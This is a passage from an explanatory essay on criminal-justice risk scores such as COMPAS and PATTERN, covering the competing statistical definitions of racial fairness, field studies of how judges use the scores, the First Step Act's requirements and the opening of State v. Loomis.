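Northpointe answered with a paper by William Dieterich, Christina Mendoza and Brennan, which mainly argued that the scores had predictive parity, meaning that a flag was right about equally often for black and white defendants. The paper called the gap in error rates "a natural consequence of using unbiased scoring rules" on groups whose scores differ. It also said that those rates were of no practical use to people working in criminal justice. This last point has some merit, since a judge knows a defendant's score but not whether he will reoffend. The company, now called Equivant, still maintains in its *Response to ProPublica* that the scores are equally accurate for both groups and that ProPublica chose the wrong statistics.

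*False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, by Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, appeared in a journal of the federal probation service, and Christopher Lowenkamp worked for the federal courts' administrative office. The three said they were not endorsing COMPAS. They feared that a mistaken alarm about bias would stall reforms that could shrink the prison population, and that courts would go back to relying on professional judgement alone.

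Their test came from educational and psychological testing, where an exam is unbiased if the same mark predicts the same later performance in every group. For risk scores, this condition is called calibration, and it means that people with the same score have the outcome equally often, whatever their group. COMPAS came close to meeting it. Police rearrested 35% of black and 29% of white defendants with a low score, 56% and 53% of those with a medium score, and 75% and 73% of those with a high one. Adding race to an equation that already included the score did not significantly improve the prediction. The AUC was 0.70 for black defendants and 0.69 for white ones.

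Some of their other criticisms are weaker. They objected that ProPublica had grouped medium scores with high ones, and recalculated the error rates counting only high scores as flags. The false positive rates fell to 14% for black defendants and 5% for white ones. That gap is smaller than ProPublica's in percentage points but larger as a ratio, and Chouldechova found a gap at every cut-off she tried. They also objected that Northpointe had designed the rearrest scales for people on probation or parole, not for people awaiting trial. But Broward County was using them on people awaiting trial, so this is a criticism of the county more than of ProPublica.

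ProPublica's critics had a stronger case against the claim in its technical analysis that a high score meant something different for each race. The statistical test behind that claim had a p-value of 0.0578, which misses even the usual threshold of 0.05, despite a sample of over 10,000. ProPublica's table of error rates does not depend on that test.

### Why both sides could say "biased"

ProPublica and Northpointe both counted mistaken flags, meaning flagged defendants whom police did not rearrest. ProPublica divided them by all defendants whom police did not rearrest, and Northpointe divided them by all flagged defendants. For black defendants, the 805 mistaken flags were 45% of the 1,795 whom police did not rearrest and 37% of the 2,174 with a flag. For white defendants, the 349 mistaken flags were 23% by ProPublica's measure and 41% by Northpointe's, so by Northpointe's measure flags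 were wrong slightly more often for white defendants.

In its answer to Northpointe, ProPublica quoted the statistician Andrew Gelman, who said such a system might be unbiased from the sentencer's point of view but biased from the defendant's. ProPublica also reported that COMPAS flagged more black defendants than police rearrested (59% versus 51%) and fewer white defendants (35% versus 39%). That comparison treats a medium score as a forecast of rearrest. Flores and colleagues reject this reading and say the categories were only ever meant to express probabilities.

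Neither side measured the mistakes that Broward's judges would have made without the score, so the dispute can't settle whether COMPAS made the county's decisions more equal or less equal.

### Why a score can rarely pass both tests

Chouldechova showed that the gap followed from predictive parity and a difference in base rates. Write p for the base rate and PPV (positive predictive value) for the share of flagged people who have the outcome. FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates. Among N people, pN have the outcome, and the tool flags pN × (1 − FNR) of them. Those people are a share PPV of everyone it flags, so the number of mistaken flags is pN × (1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV. Dividing by the (1 − p)N people without the outcome gives

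FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

If two groups have the same positive predictive value (PPV) and false negative rate (FNR) but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. For example, a tool might have a PPV of 60% and an FNR of 40% in each of two groups of 1,000 people.

| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 30% |
|---|---|---|
| People with the outcome | 500 | 300 |
| Of these, flagged | 300 | 180 |
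| People without the outcome | 500 | 700 |
| Of these, flagged | 200 | 120 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 17% |

Someone who will stay out of trouble is more than twice as likely to be flagged if he belongs to the group with the higher base rate. That group has more correct flags, so at the same PPV it also has more mistaken ones, and these are spread over fewer people who will stay out of trouble.

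The county could require a false positive rate of 17% in both groups and keep the PPV at 60%. The formula then gives an FNR of 74% in the group with the higher base rate, so the tool would miss about three-quarters of the people in that group whom police later rearrest. On the Broward data, Chouldechova estimated that equalising the false positive rates in this way would raise the false negative rate for black defendants from 28% to around 70%.

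The county could instead let the PPV differ. Suppose it wants both error rates to be 40% in both groups. In the group with the lower base rate, the tool would flag 180 people correctly and 280 mistakenly, so a flag would be right only 39% of the time. A judge who knew this would have a reason to take a flag less seriously when the defendant came from that group.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a more general result that needs no cut-off. They asked for three things:

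- Scores are calibrated within each group, so that among people with a score of 30%, three in ten have the outcome.
- People without the outcome have the same average score in both groups.
- People with the outcome have the same average score in both groups.

A short calculation shows why these conflict. If scores are calibrated, the average score in a group equals its base rate p. Let x be the average score of people without the outcome and y that of people with it. Then py + (1 − p)x = p, which rearranges to

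x = (1 − y) × p/(1 − p).

Three conditions are often asked of a risk score: that it be calibrated within each group, that people who have the predicted outcome get the same average score in both groups, and that people who don't have it also get the same average score in both groups. If the groups' base rates differ, a score can meet all three only by predicting perfectly, giving 1 to everyone who has the outcome and 0 to everyone else. A score that nearly meets all three must be nearly perfect, or the base rates must be nearly equal. This holds whatever method produces the estimates, so a judge who wrote down her own probabilities would face the same conflict.

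Northpointe was therefore right that the gap in error rates was a natural consequence of its method, but that doesn't make the gap harmless. Chouldechova worked out its effect when a flag brings a harsher penalty. Suppose a court gives flagged people twelve months in jail and everyone else none. On ProPublica's figures, among defendants who would not have reoffended, black defendants would serve an average of 12 × (0.449 − 0.235), or about 2.6, months more than white defendants. Where a flag brings help, such as a place in a treatment programme, the extra flags might be an advantage.

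These figures are also affected by using rearrest to measure reoffending. Chouldechova points out that American police cleared only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in 2015, so many people recorded as not reoffending may have done so. If police catch black offenders more often than white ones, part of the gap between their base rates of 51% and 39% comes from policing.

### PATTERN and what an equal AUC shows

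The US federal prison service scores its prisoners with PATTERN, the Prisoner Assessment Tool Targeting Estimated Risk and Needs, which the Justice Department built because the First Step Act of 2018 required such a system. PATTERN uses four points tables, with one for any rearrest and one for violent rearrest for each sex. Prisoners are classed as minimum, low, medium or high risk based on their totals. Most prisoners can earn ten days' credit towards early release for every thirty days they spend in approved programmes, and those who stay at minimum or low risk can earn fifteen.

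Supporters have used the tool's AUC to argue that it is racially neutral. *Predicting Recidivism*, by the department's research agency, the National Institute of Justice, reports that the scores predict well for white, black, Hispanic, Native American and Asian prisoners. Flores and colleagues had argued similarly about COMPAS, writing that its similar AUCs across races contradicted ProPublica's conclusions.

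A similar AUC in every group means that the tool does not rank white prisoners well and black prisoners at random. But researchers calculate each group's AUC by comparing its members only with one another, while the charge of bias is about how the tool treats members of different groups.

If someone added 20 points to the score of every Hispanic man in PATTERN's table for any rearrest, the AUC for Hispanic men would not change, because each would keep his place relative to the others. But a man with 30 points, who belongs in the low category, would move to 50 points and the medium category, and would lose the extra five days. An AUC therefore cannot reveal even this crude form of discrimination. Unequal AUCs are also poor evidence of bias, because people with similar risks are harder to rank.

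The official reviews also found a problem with calibration. The law requires a review every year, and the department's own National Institute of Justice pays outside consultants to do it. The first review, in January 2021, found mistakes in how the developers had scored and coded some items, and the department had the tool rebuilt. The National Institute of Justice's *2021 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021) reported AUCs of 0.75 to 0.79 for the new version. But among people with the same score for risk of any rearrest, black, Hispanic and Asian people were less likely to be rearrested than white people. The consultants found much the same pattern in the earlier version.

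The fourth review, the National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024), used records of 40,293 people who left federal prison in the year to September 2019. The tool's AUCs were between 0.745 and 0.776. It still overestimated the risk of any rearrest for black, Hispanic and Asian men and women relative to white men and women. For violent rearrest, *Predicting Recidivism* reports that the tool underestimated the risk for black men and women and Native American men in some tables.

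PATTERN therefore has a higher AUC than COMPAS but does worse on calibration, the test that COMPAS's defenders said mattered. If police arrest black people more readily than white people for the same conduct, the overestimate of black prisoners' risk is larger than the reviews can measure. The reviews have little independent confirmation. *Revalidation of the first step act risk assessment* (Labrecque, Hester and Gwinn, 2025) appeared in an academic journal, but Ryan Labrecque and Rhys Hester also carried out the official review as consultants.

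The department has changed the cut-offs between categories, which reduced the racial difference in who loses credit. The scores did not change, so they are still miscalibrated. In 2023 the prison service also began working with the University of California, Berkeley, on records of reconviction that could replace rearrest as the label. When the fourth review came out, nobody knew when those records would be ready.

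### What to do about the conflict

Since a county can't have every kind of equality at once, it could choose one publicly and publish the results. The law professor Sandra Mayson, in *Bias In, Bias Out*, lists the main options, including equal shares of people flagged, predictive parity, equal error rates, equal overall accuracy and an equal ratio of mistaken flags to missed reoffenders. Chouldechova thinks that giving up strict predictive parity may sometimes be the best choice. In the Broward data, letting the PPV for black and white defendants differ by five percentage points allows a wide range of error rates. A legislature could set such a margin and voters could object to it. But changing one group's error rates usually means giving it a different cut-off, and many people who want equal outcomes would oppose treating two defendants with the same score differently because of race.

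Sam Corbett-Davies and Sharad Goel, in their 2018 paper *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, reject equal error rates as a goal. They would estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible and apply the same cut-off to everyone. Their main objection is that a group's error rates depend on who is in the group. In the worked example, the group with the higher base rate had 200 mistaken flags among the 500 people who were not rearrested. Suppose police start arresting another 500 members of this group for minor offences, and none of them are flagged or rearrested. The false positive rate falls from 40% to 20%, although the same 200 people are still wrongly flagged and 500 more people have been arrested.

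This is a strong argument against using error rates as a target, though a large gap in them can still be a reason to investigate. Corbett-Davies and Goel don't consider calibration sufficient either. A bank that judged applicants only by postcode, ignoring their incomes and repayment records, could be well calibrated and still turn away reliable borrowers in poor districts. Their own rule also needs an accurate estimate of risk, which a biased label can't provide.

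Ben Green (2020), in *The False Promise of Risk Assessments*, doubts that choosing a better measure would help much. He argues that risk scores move discretion to where fewer people notice it. Interviewers can adjust their answers to get the score they think a defendant deserves, and the label "high risk" can mean a rearrest rate as low as 3.8%. In New Jersey, after several released defendants with gun charges were rearrested, the attorney general's office pressed the courts to change the tool to recommend detention for everyone facing those charges, regardless of their predicted risk.

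Green reads the impossibility result as a conflict between two ideas of equality. Formal equality means applying the same rule to everyone, and substantive equality means removing the disadvantages that produced different base rates. He takes the result as proof that formal equality can't undo those disadvantages, and he would judge any reform by whether it reduces imprisonment. But the proof shows only that some measures of fairness conflict when base rates differ, not which measure is just, and it applies to judges as much as to software. Green's case against risk scores depends more on his evidence about discretion and on his goal of a society without prisons, a goal that many supporters of bail reform do not share.

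Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who helped build the field that studies these measures, now thinks it has concentrated on the wrong object. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (2025), he argues that fairness belongs to the whole system that makes a decision, including the officials who act on a score, the appeals available to people who think it is wrong and the law that permits detention. Even if ProPublica had found no racial gap, he argues, it would still be an open question whether the state should be allowed to jail people for crimes they have not committed, and comparing error rates does little to answer it.

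Narayanan wants researchers to study what a fairness measure leaves out, such as how much a day in jail harms the person held there. The law professors Megan Stevenson and Mayson asked survey respondents whether they would rather be the victim of a crime or spend time in jail. They concluded that even short detention does so much harm that only an extremely high risk of serious crime could justify it, and that no existing tool can identify people who pose such a risk. By contrast, Chouldechova cites estimates that missing a reoffender is 2.6 to 15 times as bad as flagging someone by mistake. Under the formula for the cut-off, a county would flag everyone above a 28% risk if it accepted the lowest of those estimates, or above a 6% risk if it accepted the highest.

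Institutional reform is slow, and courts still have to decide what to do with the scores they receive. Narayanan grants that public pressure over discrimination has made companies and police forces fix some faulty systems, and that it is hard to test whether small repairs delay larger reforms. He and his co-authors on a textbook about fairness treat a gap in error rates as a sign that something in the wider system may be discriminatory, rather than as a condition for a programmer to satisfy.

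## Whether scores made judges more consistent

Most risk scores are only advice to judges, so reformers who promised uniform decisions were making a promise about judges as well as software. Stevenson and Doleac (2018), a law professor and an economist who studied court reforms in Kentucky and Virginia, describe the hope that scores would "standardize decisions" on detention and sentencing and reserve jail for the riskiest people.

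The promise contains three claims:

- Defendants with the same facts get the same score.
- Defendants with the same score get the same decision.
- The gap between courts' treatment of black and white defendants gets smaller.

A court's clerks might score every defendant by the same rules while its judges ignore the scores. Judges who followed the scores exactly might still jail more black defendants, because black defendants have longer criminal records on average. Field studies mostly support the claim that defendants are scored consistently. They also show that scores influence judges, but usually by modest amounts that vary between courtrooms, and that racial gaps have sometimes grown as a result.

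### From facts to scores

Kentucky has scored defendants before trial since 1976. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) reproduces the version in use from March 2011 to July 2013, which asked twelve yes-or-no questions. A new charge while another case was pending added 7 points, an earlier conviction for escape added 3, and most of the others added 1 or 2. A total of 0 to 5 meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high. Judges heard the category but not the total.

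Officers who enter the same answers in this table get the same total, but two officers may enter different answers for the same defendant. Suppose a defendant has a pending case (7 points), an earlier misdemeanour conviction (2), a history of drug abuse (2) and a missed court date (2). His 13 points make him a moderate risk. If the officer can't verify that the defendant has enough money to live on, he gets another point and becomes a high risk. An officer who has time to phone the defendant's employer might put him in a different category from one who doesn't.

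One of the 27 judges interviewed for *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (Esthappan, 2024) pointed out that some of the information used in risk assessments came from defendants themselves and that their full criminal history was not always available in time. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), the score that Milgram's team built, avoids part of this problem because it uses only age and criminal history, which court staff can get from records without an interview.

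### What a recommendation did in Kentucky

In June 2011 Kentucky's legislature told judges to consider the risk category and recommended that they set no money bail for defendants at low or moderate risk. Money bail is a sum that a defendant must put up to leave jail. In the months before the law, 90% of cases were low or moderate risk, but judges set no money bail in only 32% of those cases.

Megan Stevenson's 2018 study of Kentucky's reform found that the share of people released without posting bail rose by 13 percentage points in the months after it, according to The Intercept. By the start of 2016, more than half of that increase had disappeared. "Judges were going back to their prior ways," she said. Nobody checked how judges used the scores or penalised them for ignoring them. In 2013 Kentucky replaced its own tool with the PSA, but the switch changed neither the number of people released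 nor the racial disparities.

Stevenson followed release rates over time. The rates jumped suddenly, so the law is the likely cause of the early gain, but it is harder to say what caused the decline, which was spread over several years.

The economist Alex Albright (2025) could make a sharper comparison in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* because the law changed the advice for some defendants and not for others. Judges now received a recommendation against money bail for defendants with 13 points but no recommendation for those with 14. They were 12.7 percentage points less likely to set money bail for defendants with 13 points. The gap was already 6.5 percentage points before the law, because the two groups had different risk labels and somewhat different records. The recommendation therefore seems to have added about 6.2 percentage points.

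Some judges may have ignored the risk categories until the law required their use, in which case part of the 6.2 percentage points came from the categories. Albright checked this at the line between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation does not. The difference there was 7.9 percentage points before the law and 9.9 after it, which suggests judges were already using the categories in about 80% of cases (7.9 / 9.9). Allowing for the other 20%, the recommendation added 4.6 to 6.2 percentage points. Judges set no money bail for only 16% of defendants who scored 14, so this is an increase of 30% to 40%. The evidence for a causal effect is strong, since any other explanation would have to affect people who scored 13 but not people who scored 14.

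Albright argues that the recommendation reduced the blame judges expected for mistakes. The public can see a bad release but not a needless jailing, and after the law, some of the blame for a bad release fell on the legislature. Judges even became about 15 points more lenient towards people with a misdemeanour charge and no risk factors, whose low risk had already been obvious. But the results would look much the same if judges simply thought they should do what the legislature asked. Either way, the effect came from a policy that lawmakers attached to the score, not from better predictions.

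### Black and white defendants with the same score

An earlier version of the paper, Albright (2024), compared the recommendation's effect on defendants of different races in 142,089 cases. Before the law, judges set no money bail for 31% of white and 30% of black defendants. The recommendation raised the rate by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 points for black defendants. Among high-risk defendants, who got no recommendation, there was no consistent racial gap before or after the law.

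Black defendants had higher scores on average, so judges would have produced a gap of 3.3 points if they had followed the recommendation in every case. The actual gap was 9.3 points.

Stevenson told The Intercept in 2020 that Kentucky judges treated a "moderate" label as low risk for white defendants and as a sign of higher risk for black ones. Albright's later analysis suggests that most of the racial difference in the recommendation's effect came instead from differences between judges in how they responded to the law. When Albright accounted for those differences, the racial difference shrank by 75% and was no longer statistically significant.

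For example, two judges might both set no money bail for 30% of defendants, regardless of race. One sees 80 white and 20 black defendants, and the other sees 20 white and 80 black. After a reform, the first judge raises the rate to 50% for both races and the second changes nothing. Across both courts, 46 of the 100 white defendants and 34 of the 100 black defendants now avoid money bail. This creates a 12-point gap, although each judge still treats the two races alike.

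In Kentucky, judges whose share of black defendants was 10 percentage points higher responded to the recommendation about 4 points less. Albright suggests that judges in racially mixed counties felt less protected from criticism. But the link loses statistical significance after controlling for whether a county is rural, so city courts may differ for some other reason. The 2025 version of the paper leaves the racial comparison out of its abstract and conclusion, which is a reason to give the comparison less weight than the main result.

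### Sentencing in Virginia

Virginia gives judges a risk score when they sentence people for certain felonies, and recommends alternatives to prison for those with low scores. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found that the scores influenced judges' decisions, but that judges departed from the recommendations in systematic ways. The study detected no improvement in public safety and no fall in imprisonment. The state had said explicitly that the scores were meant to reduce the prison population, according to the summary of Stevenson's talk in Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *HDSI's 5th Anniversary Keynote* (2021). A 2019 version of the paper reported that people with high scores got longer sentences and people with low scores got shorter ones, and that judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

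Some of the departures reflect a disagreement about the purpose of sentencing. Young people are more likely to reoffend, so the score counts youth against them, but judges traditionally treat young offenders more leniently because they consider them less to blame. A judge who departs from the score for this reason isn't necessarily bad at prediction. *Judging Risk*, which combines sentencing data with a survey, describes judges' use of the scores in Virginia as "highly variable" and their opinions of risk assessment as divided.

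Yi-Jen "Ian" Ho, a management scientist at Tulane University, reached a more favourable conclusion after studying over 50,000 convictions in Virginia for drug offences, fraud and larceny. Tulane's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* reports that a recommendation for an alternative punishment made low-risk offenders more likely to avoid jail, by 16% for drug crimes, 11% for fraud and 6% for larceny. Jail terms fell by nearly a month on average. Overall imprisonment could still have failed to fall, since Stevenson and Doleac found that high scores led to longer sentences.

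Ho also found that 14% of offenders reoffended when the tool recommended an alternative to jail and the judge agreed, compared with almost 26% when the judge chose jail instead. He concludes that following the tool reduces reoffending, but this comparison shows only an association. The higher rate could mean that judges correctly identified dangerous people and jailed them, or that jail made people more likely to reoffend, as Ho's reading implies.

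The Virginia studies do not support the hope that scores would remove racial differences. Ho found that judges treated black and white defendants equally harshly based on the scores alone, but were less willing to accept a recommendation for leniency when the defendant was black. Black offenders were 6% less likely than similar white offenders to get an alternative punishment and served about a month longer. The summary of Stevenson's talk also mentions racial disparities in the score and its use. However, Ho found that the recommendations narrowed the sentencing gap between men and women, whom judges had sentenced more leniently.

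### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

The clearest test of whether a score changes a judge's decisions was a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, describe it as the first randomised trial of a risk score in real criminal cases. Staff calculated the PSA for every defendant, but gave it to the judge only when the case number ended in an even digit. The printout showed the scores, the facts behind them and a recommendation for cash bail or a signature bond, a signed promise to return to court. The trial ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. The first analysis covered 1,891 cases from the first twelve months and followed each for a year.

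| | Judge did not see the PSA | Judge saw the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Signature bond | 75% | 74% |
| Cash bail under $1,000 | 14% | 14% |
| Cash bail of $1,000 or more | 11% | 12% |
| Defendant missed court | 29% | 30% |
| New crime | 28% | 27% |
| New violent crime | 5% | 6% |

The columns hardly differ. Because the case number decided who got the score, a large difference would have been good evidence of an effect. The researchers also found little effect on racial differences. There were signs that the score made the judge more lenient towards women and stricter towards men with high scores, which would widen an existing gap between the sexes. That is the opposite of what Ho found in Virginia, but Imai and colleagues call their evidence only suggestive.

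The judge was slightly more consistent with the tool's recommendations after seeing them. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) compared the judge's decisions with the recommendations, which existed for every case whether or not the judge saw them. The two matched in 69.9% of cases when the judge did not see the PSA and 75.5% when the judge did. When the tool recommended cash bail, the judge imposed it 43% of the time without seeing the recommendation and 52% of the time after seeing it. When the tool recommended a signature bond, the judge agreed 85% of the time without seeing the recommendation and 89% after seeing it. The judge became harsher towards some defendants and more lenient towards others, so the totals barely changed.

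Agreement increased, but the judge's rate of mistakes did not change. The judge, with or without the score, was better than the PSA's recommendations alone at identifying who would miss court or commit a violent crime. The recommendations included cash bail for too many people who would have caused no trouble.

Random assignment makes these results more trustworthy than the Virginia comparisons, but they come from a single county. A judge who saw the scores in half of the cases may have started to weigh the same facts in the other half, which would make the two columns more alike. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses data from the trial to simulate how biases in judges' behaviour could shift the trial's estimates.

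The Dane County researchers also did not have everything that lawyers had told the judge. A second trial of the PSA, in Utah, addresses this by recording all the information available to judges when they decided. *Triage Score* (2026) uses that trial's data to compare judges alone, judges with the score and the score alone.

### Judges who follow the advice and judges who overrule it

In courts that use scores every day, judges differ greatly in how much attention they pay to them. In *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment*, a 2024 report from the research organisation RAND, Anwar, Engberg and colleagues found that 15% of judges followed release recommendations less than 40% of the time, while 22% followed them more than 70% of the time. About half of the variation was unrelated to anything the researchers could observe about the judges,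 such as their age, area or earlier job.

Judges who most often followed the recommendations released more than three times as many defendants as judges who followed them least often, with no higher rate of reoffending and smaller racial disparities in detention. Where courts assign judges in rotation, such a comparison can show the effect of coming before one judge rather than another. It is weaker evidence of what would happen if a reluctant judge began to follow the recommendations, because judges who follow them willingly may also differ in when they make exceptions.

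A study by the Data Collaborative for Justice at John Jay College covered 251,917 first court hearings in New York City from 2021 to 2023. The city's tool estimates whether a defendant will return to court, and it recommended release without conditions in 88% of cases. According to Davis Vanguard's *Judges in NYC Overrule Pretrial Release Recommendations, Study Finds*, judges followed these recommendations in 83% of misdemeanour cases, 51% of nonviolent felony cases and 30% of violent felony cases. For nonviolent felonies, the rate ranged from about 40% in Manhattan, Queens and Staten Island to 72% in the Bronx.

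In violent felony cases, judges released 26% of black, 32% of Hispanic and 43% of white defendants without conditions. The study contrasts these rates with the tool's recommendations, which favored release about equally often for all three groups (87%, 88% and 85%). But the tool's percentages cover every kind of case, so the comparison does not show that judges treated defendants with the same charge and the same recommendation differently. The figures are good evidence that judges often disagree with the tool, but they don't show why, and the researchers did not watch hearings or ask judges for their reasons.

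*Racial Disparity in Federal Pretrial Detention Recommendations* examined over 650,000 cases from 2004 to 2024 and found that racial disparities in recommendations to detain fell by 75%. They dropped sharply and lastingly after 2011, when the federal courts had fully adopted the Pretrial Risk Assessment (PTRA) score. Other changes in federal practice or in the kinds of cases could also have narrowed the gap, so the study shows an association rather than a causal effect. It measures the advice that judges received, not their rulings, which raises the possibility that scores do more to standardise the work of court staff than that of judges.

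### How judges explain what they do

Esthappan interviewed 27 judges in four large urban courts in 2022 and 2023. One called the score a "neutral tool" that stood between the prosecutor's account and the defence's. Another said that when he was in a hurry and had not read the file, he went straight to the score. Hearings in these courts typically lasted about five minutes.

Many of the same judges set the score aside when it conflicted with their own view of a case. One dismissed a high score for a 62-year-old with a tenth of a gram of crack because the score was based on a long criminal history. Esthappan later watched the same judge detain a man with a low score because he had used a high-capacity gun magazine, since her tool did not count weapons. Each decision is defensible, but two judges with different views about drugs and guns will make different exceptions.

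The interviews also support Albright's explanation about blame. One judge admitted citing the score to justify releasing someone a victim wanted jailed. Judges said they feared news reports about a defendant who hurt someone after release, but faced no similar pressure over people they had jailed unnecessarily. Esthappan concludes that they cited scores when it helped them politically and ignored scores when it did not. He recruited fewer than half of the judges who handled these hearings, and people may not describe their own motives accurately. His interviews are better evidence of the reasons judges have than of how often they act on them.

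Experiments with laypeople have found uneven reactions to risk scores. In 2019 Ben Green and the computer scientist Yiling Chen asked people they recruited online to predict how defendants would behave, and showed some of them a risk score. Those who saw the score still predicted less accurately than the score alone. It also raised their estimates more for black defendants and lowered them more for white ones. In a later experiment with 2,140 people, Green and Chen found that seeing a score made participants give more weight to risk when deciding whether to release someone. Because participants were randomly assigned, the experiments support causal claims about them, but they were not judges and their decisions had no consequences.

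### Do judges undo the benefits?

The RAND and John Jay researchers think the tools are useful and that judges lose much of the benefit by overruling them. The bail study by Angelova and colleagues supports this, finding that most judges predicted worse than the formula when they overruled it. On this view, courts should train judges, give them feedback and encourage them to follow the recommendations more often.

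Others judge a tool by what happens when people use it. Stevenson and Doleac's work in Virginia supports this approach, as does the trial in Dane County. *Man and Machine* (2026), a research review, concludes that such tools have so far had "at most modest effects" on pretrial and sentencing decisions. Most courts cannot require judges to obey a score, so an official deciding whether to buy a tool should expect effects of about this size, not the gains simulated by assuming every judge complies.

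The disagreement is partly about what counts as the tool. Angelova and colleagues held each judge's release rate fixed, so they tested how well the formula ranked people. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the recommendations Dane County actually used, which included a cut-off. A formula can rank defendants better than a judge and still give worse advice if officials set the cut-off too low. Imai and colleagues found that the county's recommendations were probably too severe unless the county considered new crimes much worse than unnecessary bail.

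When judges overrule a recommendation, they may be correcting a bad cut-off, acting on a legitimate aim that the score leaves out, or treating black defendants more harshly. A court can't tell which from the number of overrides alone. Kentucky's experience also suggests that compliance can change, because judges responded when the legislature gave them a clear default and gradually returned to their old habits when nobody followed up.

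If judges had to follow the recommendations, defendants with the same score would get the same decision, but the other effects would depend on the cut-off. In Kentucky, by Albright's figures, the requirement would have cut the racial gap in money bail from 9.3 to 3.3 percentage points. In Dane County, among the cases where the judge did not see the PSA, 36% of defendants would have been given cash bail instead of 25%.

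## How courts and legislatures took up risk scores

Judges and lawmakers endorsed risk scores years before researchers ran trials of how the scores affect judges' decisions. In 2007 the Conference of Chief Justices, whose members head the state courts, committed itself to sentencing policies based on "the best research evidence". The American Bar Association urged states to adopt risk assessment tools, and several states passed laws requiring judges to see a score before sentencing. The Wisconsin Supreme Court recounts this history in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*, its 2016 ruling on the risk assessment tool COMPAS.

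Reformers usually called the tools "evidence-based". The Pretrial Justice Institute, which campaigned against money bail, recalled in *Updated Position on Pretrial Risk Assessment Tools* (2020) that it had told counties they could have fewer people in jail, smaller racial disparities and safer communities if they used a research-based tool that was "consistent from day to day, courtroom to courtroom". The research on prediction was good by then, but the promises about race and consistency were based mostly on hope.

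Eric Holder, President Obama's attorney general, supported some uses of risk scores but opposed using them at sentencing. In an August 2014 speech to defence lawyers, published as *Attorney General Eric Holder Speaks at the National Association of Criminal Defense* (2014), he said that risk assessments had helped parole boards for years and could help prisoners earn earlier release. But he argued that a sentence should depend on the crime and the person's record, not on "the possibility of a future crime that has not taken place". He feared that scores based on education, wealth or neighbourhood would widen existing disparities. A day or so earlier he had told PBS NewsHour, in *Holder* (2014), that using group data to decide about an individual could cause "fundamental unfairness". His department asked the US Sentencing Commission, which sets federal sentencing policy, to study the use of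 risk scores at sentencing.

Holder called education and neighbourhood "static factors and immutable characteristics", but people can study or move house. He was content for judges to use criminal records, which nobody can change. His distinction makes more sense as one about blame, because a criminal record, unlike a postcode, at least partly reflects what a person has done.

### What "objective" means in the First Step Act

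Congress adopted the use of scores that Holder favoured. The First Step Act of December 2018, the law behind PATTERN, ties early release from federal prison to a risk score. *18 U.S.C. § 3635* (2020) defines the tool as "an objective and statistically validated method" for collecting and evaluating information about a prisoner's risk of reoffending. The section defines an evidence-based programme as one that research has shown to reduce reoffending or suggests is likely to. It also defines dyslexia and productive activity, but not "objective".

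The government's duties are in a neighbouring section, *§ 3631. Duties of the Attorney General*. Every year the attorney general must:

- validate the tool statistically and publish the review;
- check that the scores take account of things a prisoner can change while in prison;
- compare reoffending rates among "similarly classified prisoners" from different demographic groups, and revise the system to reduce unwarranted disparities as far as possible.

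The government therefore has to show that the scores predict reoffending and examine whether people in the same risk category reoffend at similar rates across groups. That comparison is close to calibration, the test that COMPAS's defenders preferred, and it would not detect a gap in false positive rates like the one ProPublica found. The section does not require officials to show that the tool predicts better than prison staff, or that two staff members would give the same prisoner the same score. It also does not set a level of disparity at which the department must stop using the tool. The department has kept using PATTERN although its reviews found that the scores overestimate the risk of some groups.

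The word "objective" therefore added no duty that "statistically validated" and the list above did not already impose. It most likely had its mechanical sense, that a fixed rule should replace a warden's opinion.

Federal defenders wanted Congress to keep the risk score out of release decisions. In The Appeal's *Why the First Step Act Is at Best a Baby Step*, a defender named Patton said he knew of no scoring system that researchers had validated for people in institutions. His office had proposed using the score to choose programmes for prisoners and rewarding prisoners for completing them, whatever their score. Congress linked the rewards to the score instead. In March 2020, Attorney General William Barr extended the score to a decision with much higher stakes, telling the prison service that only prisoners rated minimum risk by PATTERN, the Act's scoring tool, should get priority for release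 during the COVID-19 pandemic. Civil rights groups objected in a letter that the nonprofit Upturn published as *Why PATTERN shouldn't determine "priority release" during COVID* (2020).

### State v. Loomis

Eric Loomis asked the Wisconsin Supreme Court whether a judge could use a risk score against a defendant who could not find out how it worked. Prosecutors said he had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. Prosecutors dropped the other charges, but the plea agreement allowed the judge to take them into account.

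The report prepared for the sentencing judge included Loomis's COMPAS results, which put him at high risk on all three scales. It also said the scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether to incarcerate someone. The prosecutor still urged the judge to use them in choosing the sentence. The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime and because Loomis's history and "the risk assessment tools" suggested that he was extremely likely to reoffend.

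Loomis argued that the judge had denied him due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair legal procedure. He made three separate complaints.

Loomis based his complaint about secrecy on a defendant's right to be sentenced on accurate information. Northpointe treated the workings of COMPAS as a trade secret and would not disclose how the tool weighed the answers, so Loomis could not check the result. He cited *Gardner v. Florida*, a 1977 case in which the US Supreme Court found that a judge had violated due process by basing a death sentence partly on information the defendant had no chance to answer. Justice Ann Walsh Bradley, writing for the Wisconsin court, thought the comparison was imperfect. Loomis had seen the same COMPAS report as the judge, including 21 questions and answers about his record, such as his twelve earlier arrests. He could correct a wrong answer and argue that other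 facts showed the score was mistaken.

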